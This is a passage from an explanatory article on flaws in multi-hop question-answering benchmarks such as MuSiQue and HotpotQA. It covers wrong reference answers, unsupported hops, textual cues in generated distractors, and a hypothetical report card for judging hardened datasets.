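Models evidently got most of the 66 removed questions right, so a flawed question doesn't always lower a model's score. The method misses any wrong reference answer that all the models gave. Correcting labels doesn't remove shortcuts, so a near-perfect score on the cleaned questions isn't evidence of reasoning.

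MuSiQue has similar faults. From a sample of 80 questions, Tao and colleagues examined those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and found seven with defects:

- One asks who the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father is. All nine models named Mahmoud Mirza himself, but the reference answer is Ahmad Shah Qajar.
- One asks which county borders Bancroft's county. Several do, but the reference names one.
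- One asks when a car's body style changed, and the reference is a whole sentence about the start of worldwide sales.
- One four-hop question makes no sense as a single question.

The other three defects were also cases in which the reference was too narrow or a different answer was defensible.

These defects may now account for most of the errors that strong models make on MuSiQue. Three current models averaged 94.9% on the 73 sound questions. If they got all seven defective questions wrong, the defects would account for about two-thirds of their errors, and their average on the full 80 would be 86.6%, close to the 87.4% they scored on a larger sample.

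A question can also lack evidence for one of its hops. *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on a search system for multi-hop questions, checked whether the gold documents supported each hop. At least one hop was unsupported in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions (15%) and 95 of 6,785 2WikiMultiHopQA questions (1.4%). Excluding the unsupported questions from the MuSiQue evaluation raised all of the system's scores on that dataset.

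Strict marking lowers scores further. Vendrow and colleagues cite a HotpotQA question that asks which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French. The reference answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", so a model that answers "Salma Hayek" gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.8.

Switching to F1 isn't safe for a hardened dataset, because AddDoc's wrong answer "World's Best Defender" would score 0.67. Jiang and Bansal reported EM for this reason. A list of accepted answers for each question avoids both problems if the builder checks it against the competing answers. A language model can judge the answers instead, but people should check a sample of its decisions.

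### Cues in the new text

Hardening can replace an old shortcut with a new one. Bhuiya and colleagues told GPT-4 to write its false paragraphs in the neutral tone of a Wikipedia article, but the paragraph on the invented Maple Leaf Arena praises its "state-of-the-art facilities and spacious seating", while the gold paragraph on the real arena simply gives its capacity. A model could learn to rule out the false paragraph because of the praise, without identifying which games the question is about.

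The false paragraphs were also shorter, averaging 81 words against 96 for the originals. The team reports these averages to show that its changes didn't make the text longer, but if the difference is consistent, a model could use length as another cue to spot the false paragraphs. The instructions asked for 75 to 100 words, so the false paragraphs may also have varied less in length than real ones.

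Tao and colleagues reduce this problem by having models write sentences for both the true and the false chains, then inserting them into existing passages. Generated style therefore doesn't reveal which sentences are false, but it may reveal which ones matter, so a model could learn to skip everything else. The true chains may also be recognisable because some of their facts are split in two. For example, instead of saying that a museum displays a manuscript, the text may say that the manuscript is entry E7 in a catalogue, and elsewhere that entry E7 is on display at the museum. The paper describes splitting facts this way only for true chains, so a model might learn to trust the less direct chain.

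A builder can test for such cues by hiding the question and having a model trained on the hardened texts choose among the answers at the ends of the chains. With one true chain and two false ones, the model should be right a third of the time. A higher score means that something in the text reveals which chain is true. MuSiQue found in this way that ordinary Wikipedia distractors were easy to recognise. AddDoc's mismatched titles and CRiT-QA's separately written false paragraphs need the same test. The retraining test can also expose these cues, but it doesn't show as clearly where they come from.

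### A worked report card

Suppose a builder has 1,000 two-hop questions and tries three ways of hardening them, each meant to give every question two competing answers. The builder retrains the one-paragraph model on each version. The invented figures below are percentages of correct answers on the same questions, marked with the same lists of accepted answers, except for the last row, which gives the number of faulty questions that readers found in a sample of 100.

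| | Original | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the question only | 12 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Model with one paragraph at a time | 62 | 36 | 35 | 60 |
| Model with all paragraphs | 84 | 79 | 58 | 68 |
| People with all paragraphs | 93 | 91 | 70 | 91 |
| Faulty questions per 100 | 4 | 5 | 27 | 4 |

Version A is a success. The one-paragraph model's score has fallen close to the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers, while people do about as well as before. The full model's lead over the one-paragraph model has grown from 22 points to 43. If each human score is based on 200 questions, the two-point drop in human accuracy is well within the chance variation of about five points either way.

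Human scores fell by 23 points on Version B, and more than a quarter of its questions are faulty, so the distractors have probably given some questions a second right answer. Version B would still look just as good to a builder who tested only the one-paragraph model. Version C is harder for the full model but almost as guessable as the original, which could result from padding the text or using obscure wording.

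Hardening can succeed even if the full model's score drops. If the score had fallen to 50% on version A while people stayed at 91%, the questions would still be sound. Removing the evidence for one hop would help show whether the model had been guessing before the hardening or was distracted after it.

Tao and colleagues' results for 790 MuSiQue questions resemble version A, although they removed evidence from the input to full models instead of training a one-paragraph model. After hardening, the three current models' accuracy fell by about ten points on average, but the share of their correct answers that became wrong when one hop's evidence was missing rose from 27% to 94%. Removing a similar amount of background text from the hardened questions left 90% to 93% of correct answers intact, so the models weren't simply failing whenever the text changed.

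The models answered partly different questions correctly in the two versions, which could have distorted the comparison. The team therefore repeated it using only questions that a model got right in both versions. Dependence on each hop's evidence still rose by 67 to 70 points.
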